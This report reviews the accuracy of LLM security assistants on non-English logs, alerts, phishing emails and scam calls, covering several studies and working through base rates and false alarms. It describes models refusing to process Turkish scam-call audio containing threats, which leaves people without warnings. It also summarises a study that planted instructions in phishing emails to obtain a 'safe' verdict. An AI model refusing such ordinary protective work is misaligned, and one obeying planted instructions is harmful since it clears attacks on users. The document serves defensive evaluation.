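# How reliable LLM security assistants are on non-English system messages and new attacks

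## What security assistants do and how their errors are counted

Most organisations collect far more security data than their staff can read. Servers log every sign-in, detection software raises alerts, and employees report suspicious emails. A security assistant is a tool that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to classify, explain or investigate this data. It can be less accurate when the text is not in English, or when the attack differs from those in the data its developers used for training and testing.

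"System message" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Chatbot developers use it for the standing instructions they give a model before the user types anything, as Microsoft does in the transparency note for its consumer chatbot. The meaning that matters for security assistants is text that a computer system produces or delivers to its users, such as a log entry, event description, alert, warning, or email.

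Many security assistants are used in a security operations centre, the team that watches over an organisation's computers and networks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the team's work into detection, analysis and response. Detection includes log analysis, which means searching machine records for unusual entries. Analysis starts with alert triage, in which someone, usually a junior analyst, decides whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Email screening involves much the same decision about messages that may be phishing (attempts to trick the reader into giving up passwords or money).

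Ordinary users also want help, and they have no security analyst to ask. *ChatIDS* (Jüttner, Grimmer and Buchmann, 2023), an early design for home users, used GPT-3.5 to turn network alerts such as "MALWARE-CNC Harakit botnet traffic" into plain instructions. More often, people ask a general chatbot whether a message is a scam.

### One message, from log to action

In a password spray, an attacker tries a common password on many accounts. Each failed attempt leaves a log entry. Monitoring software collects these entries from across the organisation and parses them, splitting each into fields such as time, account and network address and putting the fields into a common format. The software then applies rules and thresholds to the parsed entries and raises an alert if enough failures match a rule.

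Errors can occur before an LLM is involved. If no rule fires, there is no alert to triage. A parser written for English may also mishandle localised messages, whose wording depends on the machine's language setting.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, which handles password-spray alerts in a preview version, starts automatically when a supported alert appears. The next step is to retrieve context, because an alert alone seldom shows whether an attack took place. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" in its overview of Security Copilot, the agent's platform. Connectors to other products fetch event logs, related alerts, company policies and reports on known attackers, and the platform adds this material to the prompt before the model receives it. Microsoft warns in the product's application card that results may be incomplete if a relevant data source is missing or out of date.

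The agent has more evidence when it assesses a reported email. According to Microsoft's description of the email version, it analyses the text, opens links and attachments in an isolated environment, examines screenshots and consults threat intelligence. Some of that evidence does not depend on the email's language. For example, a malicious attachment behaves the same way whether the email is in English or Hungarian.

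The agent then classifies the alert as a true or false positive and writes an explanation. It closes alerts it judges to be false positives and leaves the others open for an analyst. Wrongly clearing a real attack is therefore much more serious than wrongly flagging a harmless email, because the attack leaves the queue. An analyst will look at the flagged email and can correct the verdict, though this takes some time. Microsoft says in a note on the preview versions of six agents that none of them takes an action that cannot be undone. A closed alert can be reopened, but only if somebody has a reason to do so.

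Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested whether people would catch these misses if they also reviewed the items the agent had cleared. The study used Microsoft's agent and 167 professional analysts, each of whom judged a queue of 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked without them. Because the agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the pool, Bono created some by changing the verdict on malicious emails to "harmless" and attaching a plausible justification. Analysts who saw these false verdicts missed 46% of the attacks, while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. False alarms had no comparable effect. Analysts wrongly agreed with 54% of the manufactured "malicious" verdicts, and the control group misjudged 48% of the same emails, a difference well within chance.

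Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing what the agent has cleared. The same numbers could also mean that if the agent's recall drops, analysts will not make up much of the loss. The evidence is narrow, though. Only ten emails carried a deliberately false "harmless" verdict, and the agent had classified all of them correctly, so they may be easier than the ones it really misses. Bono works for the vendor, and the main text does not give the languages of the emails.

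### Counting errors

Every verdict falls into one of four groups: attacks flagged, attacks missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items left alone. The usual measures are ratios of the counts in these groups.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks.
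- The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks.

The table applies them to invented counts for an imaginary tool, with 10,000 items in each column.

| Invented counts | Balanced test set | Working queue | Same queue after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 4,500 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless items | 5,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Harmless items flagged | 100 | 198 | 495 |
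| Base rate | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Precision | 98% | 31% | 11% |

Between the test set and the working queue the tool has not changed at all. It catches the same share of attacks and raises false alarms on the same share of harmless items, yet precision falls from 98% to 31%, because harmless items now outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the relation is:

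precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a real queue, and estimating one from the other requires the base rates of both the test set and the queue.

The last column shows a distribution shift, a difference between the data a tool was built on and the data it is used on. A change of language and a new kind of attack are both distribution shifts. In the invented case, the tool now misses 40 attacks instead of 10, but overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, falls only from 98% to 95%. A tool that flagged nothing would score 99% on the same queue, so accuracy alone is a poor guide wherever attacks are rare.

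Averages can hide poor recall in one language in much the same way. If recall is 90% in English and 60% in another language, and 5% of attacks arrive in that language, overall recall is 88.5%. The weakness would be easy to miss on a dashboard.

Figures for deployed tools are scarce, but Bono gives enough for a rough calculation. About 12% of the emails that Microsoft employees reported were malicious, and the company's internal measurements on large samples put the agent's precision and recall both near 80%. If these figures describe the same set of emails, then among 10,000 reported emails the agent would catch 960 of 1,200 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 240 of the 8,800 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would drop to about 23% if only 1% of the emails were malicious. For comparison, human analysts in the control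 group found 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious.

A test also needs harmless items to measure false alarms. Jüttner and colleagues wanted their home users to be able to judge whether an alert was false, but all 20 alerts in their experiment called for action. Such a set can be used to test whether an explanation is clear, but not how often it would alarm users needlessly.

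### Where language enters

The user's question, the evidence the model examines, and the model's answer may each be in a different language. For example, an analyst in Seoul may ask in Korean about an email in Polish and want the answer in English for a colleague.

Vendors' language lists mostly cover the languages in which users can ask questions and get answers. In June 2026 Microsoft listed 25 languages for the interface of Security Copilot and nine of them for prompting: English, Spanish, Japanese, French, German, Brazilian Portuguese, Italian, Simplified Chinese and Korean. The other sixteen, including Arabic, Russian, Turkish, Polish and Ukrainian, were listed only for the interface, and a prompt in an unsupported language produces an error. The list of prompting languages has grown slowly. Microsoft (2024) announced eight for the launch in April 2024, and an earlier copy of Microsoft's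 list had Korean for the interface only.

Dutch is on the list for the interface only, but in one of Microsoft's own examples a user asks in English for a response in Dutch and gets one. Apparently the product can answer in at least one language in which it does not officially take questions.

The list gives no accuracy figure for any language and doesn't mention logs, alerts or emails in languages other than the user's. An analyst can ask a question in English, which is supported, about a log full of Thai text, and the documentation doesn't indicate how good the answer will be. The gap is wider for the triage agent, which starts when an alert appears and not when someone types a question, so an error message for unsupported prompts presumably never appears.

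Microsoft is more candid in the application card for Copilot in Defender, the version of Security Copilot inside its main security product. It says that it designed and evaluated the application primarily in English, and that using unsupported languages may reduce accuracy or produce incomplete responses. It does not say how large the reduction is. The quality measures on the card are groundedness (whether the source data support the output), coherence, fluency and similarity to an expert's answer. These measures describe the generated text, and a fluent, coherent summary can still wrongly label an attack as harmless. The card also lists classification accuracy as a measure for the triage agents, but gives no figures, either overall or by language.

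Microsoft states that it has broadly tested the output quality of Microsoft Copilot, its general office assistant, in each supported language. The Security Copilot list has no such statement. Even the Microsoft Copilot statement covers only output quality, so an organisation whose mail is mostly Polish or Arabic could not use it to work out the recall of its phishing filter.

### A baseline for advice, in English

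Advice to ordinary users has to be scored differently, because a question such as "how do I get my account back?" has many acceptable answers. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), from University College London and Google, tests this kind of advice with 450 questions taken from Reddit posts, 50 for each of nine topics, including scams, compromised accounts and harassment. The researchers rephrased the questions to protect the people who had written them.

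Experts then wrote a separate marking scheme for every question. One question is about Tor bridges, which help people hide that they are using the Tor anonymity network. A response earns five points for explaining how bridges disguise traffic and another five for avoiding the false claim that they do not conceal the use of Tor. Every scheme also awards points for delivery, such as relevance and tone. The score is the share of available points that the response earns. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the responses. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery, so the factual scores are more trustworthy.

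The 18 models averaged 82% over five attempts at each question. GPT 5.0 did best, at 87%. Scams were the easiest topic (88%), and questions about reporting or removing content were the hardest (77%). These scores are shares of rubric points, not recall, so a response that scores 82% may be missing a minor detail or may contain one dangerous sentence in otherwise good advice.

Low scores matter more for safety. Meiklejohn and colleagues treat scores below 65% as poor. They say one response in ten was poor, but their exact figure is 14%, which is closer to one in seven. The share of poor responses ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. For a question about moving a file into an encrypted vault and securely deleting it, the models' responses praised the vault but didn't mention that the original copy stays on the disk. Chance also affects scores, and Google reports a standard deviation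 of up to 12% for identical questions. Several of the tested models now have successors. Google states that its newer Gemini 4 Carbon improves on two earlier Gemini models, but its announcement doesn't give the scores.

All 450 HelpBench questions are in English, and they come from posts written between 2021 and 2024, so they don't cover kinds of scam that appeared later. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave other languages to future work. They argue that translating the existing questions would not be enough, since Reddit represents local language and culture poorly. Measuring a language gap, the difference in score between English and another language on matched material, would require a second set of questions and marking schemes to compare with HelpBench's English set.

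## Logs and event messages in other languages

Windows stores the data of an event, such as an account name and an error code, rather than a finished message. When someone opens the log, a program creates a localised message by inserting the data into a template in the language of that person's machine. Two people can therefore read the same record in different languages.

According to *Localized Logs*, a section of a Microsoft protocol specification, an exported log file doesn't contain the text for an event's description, level, task or keywords. Windows can generate a second file with this text in whatever language a support engineer needs. For every program that wrote events, the second file lists each numeric value with its translated phrase, and it ends with a translated description of every event in the log. An engineer in Japan could then read a German company's log in Japanese.

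### A failed logon in more than one language

Windows records event 4625 whenever a logon fails, so a password spray against Windows accounts produces many of these events. Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on* includes a sample record for an account named Auditor. The record has 21 data fields, including TargetUserName and Status.

EventSentry's *Event ID 4625* reproduces the English template, which has numbered placeholders for these fields, such as "Account Name: %6" and "Failure Reason: %9". Each number is a field's position in the record. Field six, TargetUserName, contains "Auditor" in the sample, so the line becomes "Account Name: Auditor". Field nine contains only the reference %%2307. Windows also looks up the phrase for that reference, and an English reader sees "Account locked out".

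| Part of the event | Stored record | Displayed in English | Displayed in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 4625 | An account failed to log on. | Anmeldung eines Kontos fehlgeschlagen (German) |
| Keyword | 0x8010000000000000 | Audit Failure | 稽核失敗 (Traditional Chinese) |
| Failure reason | %%2307 | Account locked out | Translated phrase |
| Status | 0xc0000234 | Same code | Same code |
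| Account | TargetUserName: Auditor | Account Name: Auditor | Translated label, same name |
| Time | 2015-09-08, 22:54:54 UTC | 9/8/2015 3:54:54 PM (Seattle) | 09.09.2015 00:54:54 (Berlin) |

The Chinese label comes from a real machine. 東部謝傳翊 (2023) posted an event in *How fix to EventID 4625*, a request for help on Microsoft's forum, with 稽核失敗 ("audit failure") at the top and English field names below it. The label is "Audit Failure" in *Audit failure 4625*, a Microsoft forum thread in English.

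The German description, which appears in a support article by the security vendor WithSecure, is less certain. The Japanese version of the article has アカウントがログオンに失敗しました and a notice that the text is a machine translation. The wording in Windows itself may differ.

Some values change along with the labels. Event Viewer, the Windows program for reading logs, replaces an account's security identifier with a name when it can, so S-1-5-18 becomes SYSTEM. Windows translates the names of some built-in accounts and groups. On a German machine, the Administrators group is called Administratoren, but its identifier is the same in every language.

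### How translated text leads to errors

Translated wording does not reach monitoring products that read only the stored fields, but it can cause problems for products, scripts and people that work from the displayed text.

A parser written for English might find the account by looking for the label "Account Name:". A German message has a different label, so the parser leaves the account field empty. A rule that counts failed logons per account then has nothing to count, so no alert reaches the security assistant, even if the assistant can read German well.

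Searches can fail less visibly. NetWitness (2017), a monitoring vendor, published an example of what its software extracts from the raw log of event 4625. One field contains the phrase "Unknown user name or bad password." and another contains the code 0xC000006D. In a company with machines in several languages, a search for the English phrase would find only the events with English text, and the analyst would see no sign that others were missing. A search for the code would find the events from every machine.

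Text can also become garbled when it moves between machines. Computers store text as numbers, and a program that uses the wrong table to turn the numbers back into letters may show the German word "für" as "fÃ¼r". Digits and unaccented Latin letters usually still display correctly, so a status code may be legible in an otherwise garbled message.

A small example is the account name EXAMPLE¥WIN11_64JP_08$ in an English summary of a logon. The summary appears in *Graph-Aware LLM for Windows Logons with a Closed-Loop Guarded Detection Agent*, a set of slides by Shusei Tomonaga, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response team. Windows puts a backslash between the domain and the account, but the summary has a yen sign there, presumably because older Japanese character sets use the same code for both. A parser that splits the string at the backslash would treat the whole string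 as one name.

Dates can also cause errors. The sample record in the table has a single unambiguous time, but Seattle and Berlin display different dates for it because it was already past midnight in Berlin. A parser that expects the day first would read the Seattle date as 9 August. A rule that counts failures within a set period would then miss the event, and an LLM reconstructing the attack would put it at the wrong point in the timeline.

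An LLM probably handles unfamiliar labels better than a parser does, since it does not need an exact match. But it could still confuse the two accounts in event 4625. The displayed text has two lines labelled "Account Name", one for the account that reported the failure, often the computer's own, and one for the account that someone tried to use. Only the headings above the lines distinguish them, so a model that misreads a translated heading could name the wrong account as the target. In the thread on Microsoft's forum, the two accounts are LT000121$ and lt121, which are easy to mix up even in English. The stored record is unambiguous because its fields are named SubjectUserName and TargetUserName.

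### Passing fields instead of displayed text

The obvious remedy is to give the model the stored fields without the displayed message. The prompt then contains the event number, the English field names and the codes, none of which depend on the machine's language setting.

An event's fields can be more informative than its message text, even for an English reader. *Event ID 4625, Failed Login* (Anonymous, 2024) shows an event with the reason "Unknown user name or bad password" and the sub-status code 0xC0000064. According to Microsoft, this code means a bad user name, and several in a row can be a sign that someone is trying out names to see which exist. The code for a bad password is 0xC000006A, which a password spray on existing accounts should produce.

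Tomonaga built an LLM agent that works from log fields. The software turns logon events into a graph, with accounts and computers as points and logons as the lines between them. Each line has an event number, logon type, authentication method and status code. The agent queries the graph and gets back short rows of these values. Its rules require it to back every claim with event numbers, times, computers and statuses, so an analyst can check a claim without reading a message in a foreign language.

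The main reason for this design was the size of the logs, not their language. Tomonaga estimates that one 600 MB log with 1.23 million events would be about 577 million tokens, the units in which a model reads text. Sending all of it to GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,000 and take more than 1,400 requests.

On a public dataset, the agent had a precision of 90% and a recall of 93%, measured against the accounts flagged by Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. The figures therefore show how far the agent agrees with the rules. If the rules missed a compromised account, the test counted it as harmless, and flagging it lowered the agent's precision. The rest of the evaluation covered repeatability, types of attack and a real incident. Tomonaga did not list a comparison of languages, so the benefit for non-English machines is inferred from the design rather than measured.

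Whoever chooses the fields can also leave out something important. Tomonaga's sample queries return the status code but not the sub-status, which shows whether the user name or the password was wrong. For the event that Anonymous posted, the agent would get the status code 0xC000006D, which can mean either.

A model also can't interpret a code such as %%2307 unless its training data or prompt explains it. A short English glossary in the prompt would cover the common codes. Alternatively, the organisation could have Windows regenerate the descriptions in English, which the protocol Microsoft describes allows for an exported log. The model would then receive the fields and an English description without anyone having to translate the original.

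None of this helps with messages that have few fields. Vaarandi and Bahşi (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Template Detection from Security Event Logs*, point out that a significant part of log messages is still unstructured or only partly structured. In syslog, a format common on Linux, the time, computer and program name have their own fields, but the most informative part is a free-form string. One of their examples is "Failed password for felix from 192.168.2.39 port 59020 ssh2", where the user and the address appear only as words in the text.

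Vaarandi and Bahşi use an LLM to recover the structure. Their method groups messages by program and gives the model a small batch at a time. The model returns templates with wildcards for the parts that vary, such as the user and the address, and a parser can then use the templates to extract fields. The researchers chose small models that run on an organisation's own computers because security logs contain sensitive account information. The method does not require English, though small models may well be weaker in other languages. Some free-text messages written in English are also never translated, so they appear in English even on a Thai machine.

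Text that people write stays in their language even in a structured record, which can contain an Arabic file name or a Korean comment in a script, and the model still has to read it. For event 4625, Microsoft suggests checking the name of the program behind the logon for forbidden words such as "mimikatz", the name of a password-stealing tool. This check catches only the words and spellings someone has put on the list.

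Sometimes people discard the fields. A person who copies a warning from the screen into a chatbot passes on only the displayed text, as two of the three forum users did with their failed logons. An administrator who saves a log as plain text and deletes the original also loses the fields.

A field's name can also be misleading. In the articles quoted above, WithSecure explains that for event 4625 its portal shows the last user who logged on to the device successfully instead of the account whose logon failed. Customers have to download the event XML to see the right name. An assistant given the portal's "user name" field would blame the wrong person regardless of language.

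### LogEval's comparison of Chinese and English

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LogEval*, compared Chinese and English on log analysis. They tested 18 models on four tasks, with 4,000 log entries for each:

- Parsing meant turning an entry into a template.
- Anomaly detection meant marking an entry as normal or abnormal.
- Fault diagnosis meant choosing the type of fault from a list.
- Summarisation meant condensing 20 entries at a time.

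The logs came from sources including supercomputers, distributed computing systems, Alibaba Cloud and China Mobile. The researchers wrote prompts in both languages and ran each task with and without worked examples.

The table shows the accuracy of five models when the prompt included examples. For fault diagnosis, the researchers asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

| Accuracy with examples, Chinese / English | Parsing | Fault diagnosis | Summarisation |
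|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.3% / 87.3% | 88.7% / 93.1% | 54.6% / 54.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.1% / 86.7% | 53.8% / 79.8% | 46.5% / 58.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 88.1% / 80.1% | 50.3% / 59.3% | 60.6% / 85.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 70.9% / 53.3% | 86.8% / 79.9% | 94.5% / 62.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 10.2% / 6.4% | 7.5% / 51.6% | 48.5% / 33.5% |

The models did not consistently do better in English than in Chinese. On parsing with examples, nine of the 18 models did better in Chinese and nine in English. On fault diagnosis, 13 did better in English when given examples, but 11 did better in Chinese without them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better in Chinese on all three tasks in the table. LLaMA-2-70B, from Meta, scored 44 points lower on fault diagnosis in Chinese than in English. Cui and colleagues conclude that models tuned for Chinese did better in both languages than models without that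 tuning.

Some of the differences between languages probably have little to do with how well a model understands them. Without examples, GPT-4 parsed 68% of log entries correctly in Chinese and 48% in English. With examples, the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to three. Examples show the expected answer format, so the English prompts may have explained that format less clearly.

Anomaly detection is the task closest to spotting attacks, but its results are the hardest to use. Apparently only about 3% of the entries were abnormal, which makes accuracy a poor measure of detection. NeuralLog, an older method that the researchers ran for comparison, scored 97% without finding a single anomaly. LLaMA-2-7B's scores of 94% in English and 19% in Chinese are therefore weak evidence that it detects anomalies better in English.

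The researchers also report F1, which combines precision and recall and is zero for a tool that finds nothing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LLaMA-2-7B's F1 was 0.095 in English and 0.006 in Chinese, so it was poor in both. GPT-4 without examples scored 0.097 in each language.

Some of the F1 scores cannot be right. For LogRobust, another older method, Cui and colleagues report a precision of 0.33, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.09, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.41. This undermines their claim that LLMs generally beat the older methods on this task. Qwen1.5-72B's Chinese result with examples has an accuracy of 33% and an F1 of 0.495. If both describe the same answers, about a third of the entries must have been abnormal, which contradicts the 3% share.

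Scoring may have added to the confusion, because a program extracted each answer by matching patterns, and some models replied with a mix of "normal", "abnormal" and their Chinese equivalents.

LogEval's prompts and answer labels are in English and Chinese, but it is unclear whether the researchers also translated the log entries. The anomalies in it are system faults, not attacks. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have been released since. Chinese is also one of the languages with the most training text, so the results don't show how well models handle languages with little.

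### What a direct test would require

None of these studies set out to compare languages on the same security events, so they don't establish how large the language gap is on security logs. Results on phishing emails are not a substitute, because the wording of a phishing email is part of the attack, whereas event 4625 has the same fixed description whether the cause was an attacker or an employee who forgot a password.

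A direct test would give a model the same attacks and harmless events as English text, as text in other languages, and as fields without message text. Comparing recall and false-positive rates across the three would show how much worse the model performs on text in other languages, and how much of that loss disappears when it receives only fields.

Much of the material for such a test exists. *Advancing Cyber Threat Detection Through Host-Based Security Log Analysis* (Nikitchuk, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o can detect and classify 1,064 attack techniques simulated on a Windows machine. The thesis comes with the logs and the script that produced them. Other researchers can replace the default Windows 10 installation with their own, such as a German or Thai one.

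Researchers testing LLMs on non-English logs would first have to remove or replace the English names of attack tools. Otherwise, a model could use those names to detect attacks without interpreting the German or Thai text around them. Nikitchuk replaced the names of attack tools and scripts in the data after finding that ChatGPT identified traces of the simulation software as signs of a possible security test.

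## Phishing and scam messages in other languages

An email has fewer parts that stay the same across languages than a Windows event, which keeps its number and codes even when the text around them is in German. A tool can check the email's links and sender, but to decide whether a request for money is plausible, it has to read the message in its original language.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on the same emails in English, Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. They took 190 legitimate and 10 phishing emails in English and had a model translate them into the other three languages. They then removed emails that had no ordinary text, which left 170 legitimate and nine phishing emails in each language. Each model labelled every email as phishing or safe from its text alone.

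| Language | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 32.0% | 8 of 25 |
| English | Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 66.7% | 8 of 12 |
| English | Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 9 of 50 |
| Bangla | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 12.9% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Bangla | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 30.6% | 14.8% | 9 of 61 |
| Bangla | Grok-3 | 100% | 44.1% | 10.7% | 9 of 84 |
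| Chinese | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 14.1% | 25.0% | 8 of 32 |
| Chinese | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 17.1% | 23.7% | 9 of 38 |
| Chinese | Grok-3 | 100% | 44.7% | 10.6% | 9 of 85 |
| Hindi | GPT-4o | 100% | 14.1% | 27.3% | 9 of 33 |
| Hindi | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 9 of 51 |
| Hindi | Grok-3 | 100% | 41.2% | 11.4% | 9 of 79 |

The last column shows how many of the flagged emails really were phishing. Hasan and colleagues give these results as percentages, but the percentages in every row match whole numbers of emails, so readers can work out the counts.

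All three models caught at least as many attacks in translated emails as in English ones, but they also flagged more legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most. It flagged 12 emails in English, of which eight were attacks, and 61 in Bangla, of which nine were attacks, so its precision fell from 67% to 15%.

### What the false alarms would cost

About 5% of the emails in the test were phishing. Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 emails, of which only 1% are phishing and 9,900 are legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4 would raise about 238 false alarms at its English false-positive rate of 2.4%, and about 3,029 at its Bangla rate of 30.6%. If recall also matched the test, an analyst would have to open about four flagged emails to find one attack in English, and about 31 in Bangla.

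If 5% of the 10,000 emails were in Bangla and the rest in English, the Bangla emails would cause about 40% of the false alarms. The assistant would wrongly flag about 151 of the 495 legitimate Bangla emails and about 226 of the 9,405 legitimate English ones. If it also blocked the emails it flagged, people writing in Bangla would lose legitimate emails about 13 times as often as people writing in English.

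The best model in English was not the best in the other languages, at least on false alarms. An organisation that looked only at the English results would probably choose Claude Sonnet 4, but on a queue of 10,000 Bangla emails, GPT-4o would raise about 1,277 false alarms, fewer than half as many as Claude Sonnet 4.

### Chance and translation

Nine phishing emails are too few to measure recall precisely. A model with a true recall of 66% would catch all nine about one time in 40 (0.66⁹ ≈ 0.024), so the 95% confidence interval for nine out of nine runs from about 66% to 100%. For eight out of nine, it runs from about 52% to nearly 100%. The test therefore can't show whether translation helps or harms recall, and the extra attack that Claude Sonnet 4 caught could easily be due to chance.

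The false-positive rates are more certain because there were 170 legitimate emails. For Claude Sonnet 4, the interval is roughly 1% to 6% in English and 24% to 38% in Bangla. Grok-3's increase, from 41 false alarms in English to at least 70 in each other language, is also too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's increase was smaller, from 17 false alarms in English to 22 in Bangla and 24 in both Chinese and Hindi. Hasan and colleagues describe this as a 37% increase, but chance could explain a difference of about six emails per language.

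A bigger problem is that all the non-English emails were translations, not originals written by native speakers. Translation can leave awkward phrasing, and one of the study's prompts lists grammatical or stylistic irregularities among the signs of phishing. Even with good grammar, an email in Bangla about English-speaking colleagues and companies may seem odd. The models may have reacted to these oddities rather than to the language itself. Translating the legitimate emails into Bangla and back into English would be one way to test this. If the models raised more false alarms on the resulting English text than on the originals, translation would be at least part of the cause.

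Precision also depends on the prompt. On a separate set of 200 English emails, GPT-4o's precision was 58% with the prompt that lists signs of phishing and 76% with one that only asks for a label. For Grok-3, the figures were 34% and 71%. These results are less trustworthy than the language comparison. The set had 20 phishing emails, and several of the recall figures don't correspond to a whole number of emails. For example, 97.5% recall would mean detecting 19.5 of the 20. Averaging over several runs could produce such a figure, but Hasan and colleagues describe the tests as single-pass.

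### Rewritten emails and planted instructions

Another experiment in the study hints at how much the models rely on style. Hasan and colleagues took 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English without changing what they asked for. After discarding failed rewrites, they had 189 left. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of them (12.7%), GPT-4o missed eight (4.2%) and Grok-3 missed none.

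Claude Sonnet 4 missed the most attacks once the bad writing was gone, and its false-positive rate rose the most after translation, which may have made legitimate emails read badly. Both results would make sense if it relies heavily on writing style, but with only three models to compare, this is a guess.

Hasan and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to an email to change what the model does. They added one instruction, meant to get a "safe" verdict, to 1,000 phishing emails. Grok-3 then labelled 12.3% of them safe, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instruction may not have caused all of these misses, since the researchers had not first removed emails that the models would miss anyway.

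A second test added six kinds of instruction to the 189 emails from the rewriting experiment, making 1,134 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% of them, Grok-3 1.6% and GPT-4o 1.1%. If these emails were the rewritten versions, as the description suggests, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did better with the planted instructions than without them, perhaps because an email that tells its reader to call it safe looks suspicious. The models' perfect precision was guaranteed, because the test included no legitimate emails to flag by mistake.

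The study's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but its results for rewriting and prompt injection range from 0% to 12.7%. The only figures near 40% are Grok-3's false-positive rates on translated emails, which are a problem for people whose mail gets flagged but don't directly help an attacker. The study did not combine translation with rewriting or prompt injection, so it has no results for a rewritten phishing email in Hindi or a planted instruction in Bangla.

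### Scams in Chinese and English

*Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on scams in Chinese and English. The models had to say how they would respond to each message, rather than label it as in Hasan and colleagues' test, and the message became more persuasive if a model hesitated.

The researchers began with 146 real fraud cases from news reports, social media and other sources. They listed the tricks and aims behind these cases and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write new scams from them. After cleaning, they had 2,141 scams. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three further versions of each, adding credible details, then urgency, then an emotional appeal, which brought the total to 8,564 texts, half in each language.

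In each trial, a model receives the first version and replies. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the reply recognises the scam, falls for it or asks for more information. If it asks for more, the model gets the next version. A model that has not recognised the scam after four rounds fails.

Each model took the test both as a general assistant and in a role, such as a job seeker deciding whether to apply. The table shows the share of scams that six of the models recognised.

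| Model | All scams, both settings | Phishing, as an assistant | Phishing, in a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 95% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 74% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 67% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64% | 63% | 43% |
| GLM-3-turbo | 39% | 51% | 26% |

Recognition of fake job advertisements dropped the most between settings. GPT-4o recognised 77% of them when acting as an assistant and 1% when playing a role. One advertisement offered up to 40,000 yuan a month for forwarding parcels from home. GPT-4o's first response raised concerns about the unclear shipments and the emphasis on recruiting friends. The second version of the advertisement added a company registration number, well-known partner firms and a deadline, and GPT-4o's response leaned towards applying.

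All the models except Doubao-lite-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, recognised more scams in English than in Chinese. The difference was especially large for Meta's Llama models. Yang and colleagues show the difference in a chart without exact figures.

The scoring makes it hard to know how much of the difference is real. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with people's on 50 replies in each language, and the two agreed on 76% of the English replies and 70% of the Chinese ones. The instructions also tell GPT-4o-mini to count a reply as recognising the scam if it contains a word such as "suspicious" or "risk", even if the reply expresses trust as well. The English and Chinese scams may also differ in more than language, because DeepSeek-R1 received separate prompts for each.

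*Fraud-R1* includes no legitimate messages, so a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. Hasan and colleagues used enough legitimate emails to measure false alarms but too few attacks to measure recall.

The two studies gave models different tasks, which may explain why translated emails raised more suspicion and Chinese scams raised less. A prompt that asks a model to choose between "phishing" and "safe" already raises the possibility of phishing, and the model can choose "phishing" whenever the text seems odd. A model asked what it would do with a message may never mention fraud. The same model could therefore flag too many legitimate emails as a filter and miss too many scams as a general chatbot.

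### Turkish phone calls

For *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) collected untranslated recordings of 50 scam calls and 50 harmless calls from YouTube. A native speaker checked that the scam calls were fraudulent. The researchers describe Turkish as a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for training models.

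The study tested seven models: three versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and three versions of Qwen. Each model judged every call from the audio, from an automatic transcript and from a transcript corrected by a fluent speaker.

| Input | Recall across the seven models | Precision across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 88–100% | 94–100% |
| Automatic transcript | 96–100% | 100% |
| Corrected transcript | 96–100% | 100% |

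Correcting the transcripts made almost no difference. The audio results were worse mostly because models refused to process some calls with swearing or threatening content, such as a caller posing as a police officer. Eren and colleagues count a refusal as a missed scam, which seems fair for a tool meant to warn people during a call, because a refusal gives them no warning. Scammers often use this kind of intimidation, so the refusals affect the calls where a warning matters most.

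No model raised a false alarm on the call transcripts, a very different result from the one on translated emails. But zero out of 50 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, 10,000 calls of which 1% were scams would produce nearly 700 false alarms.

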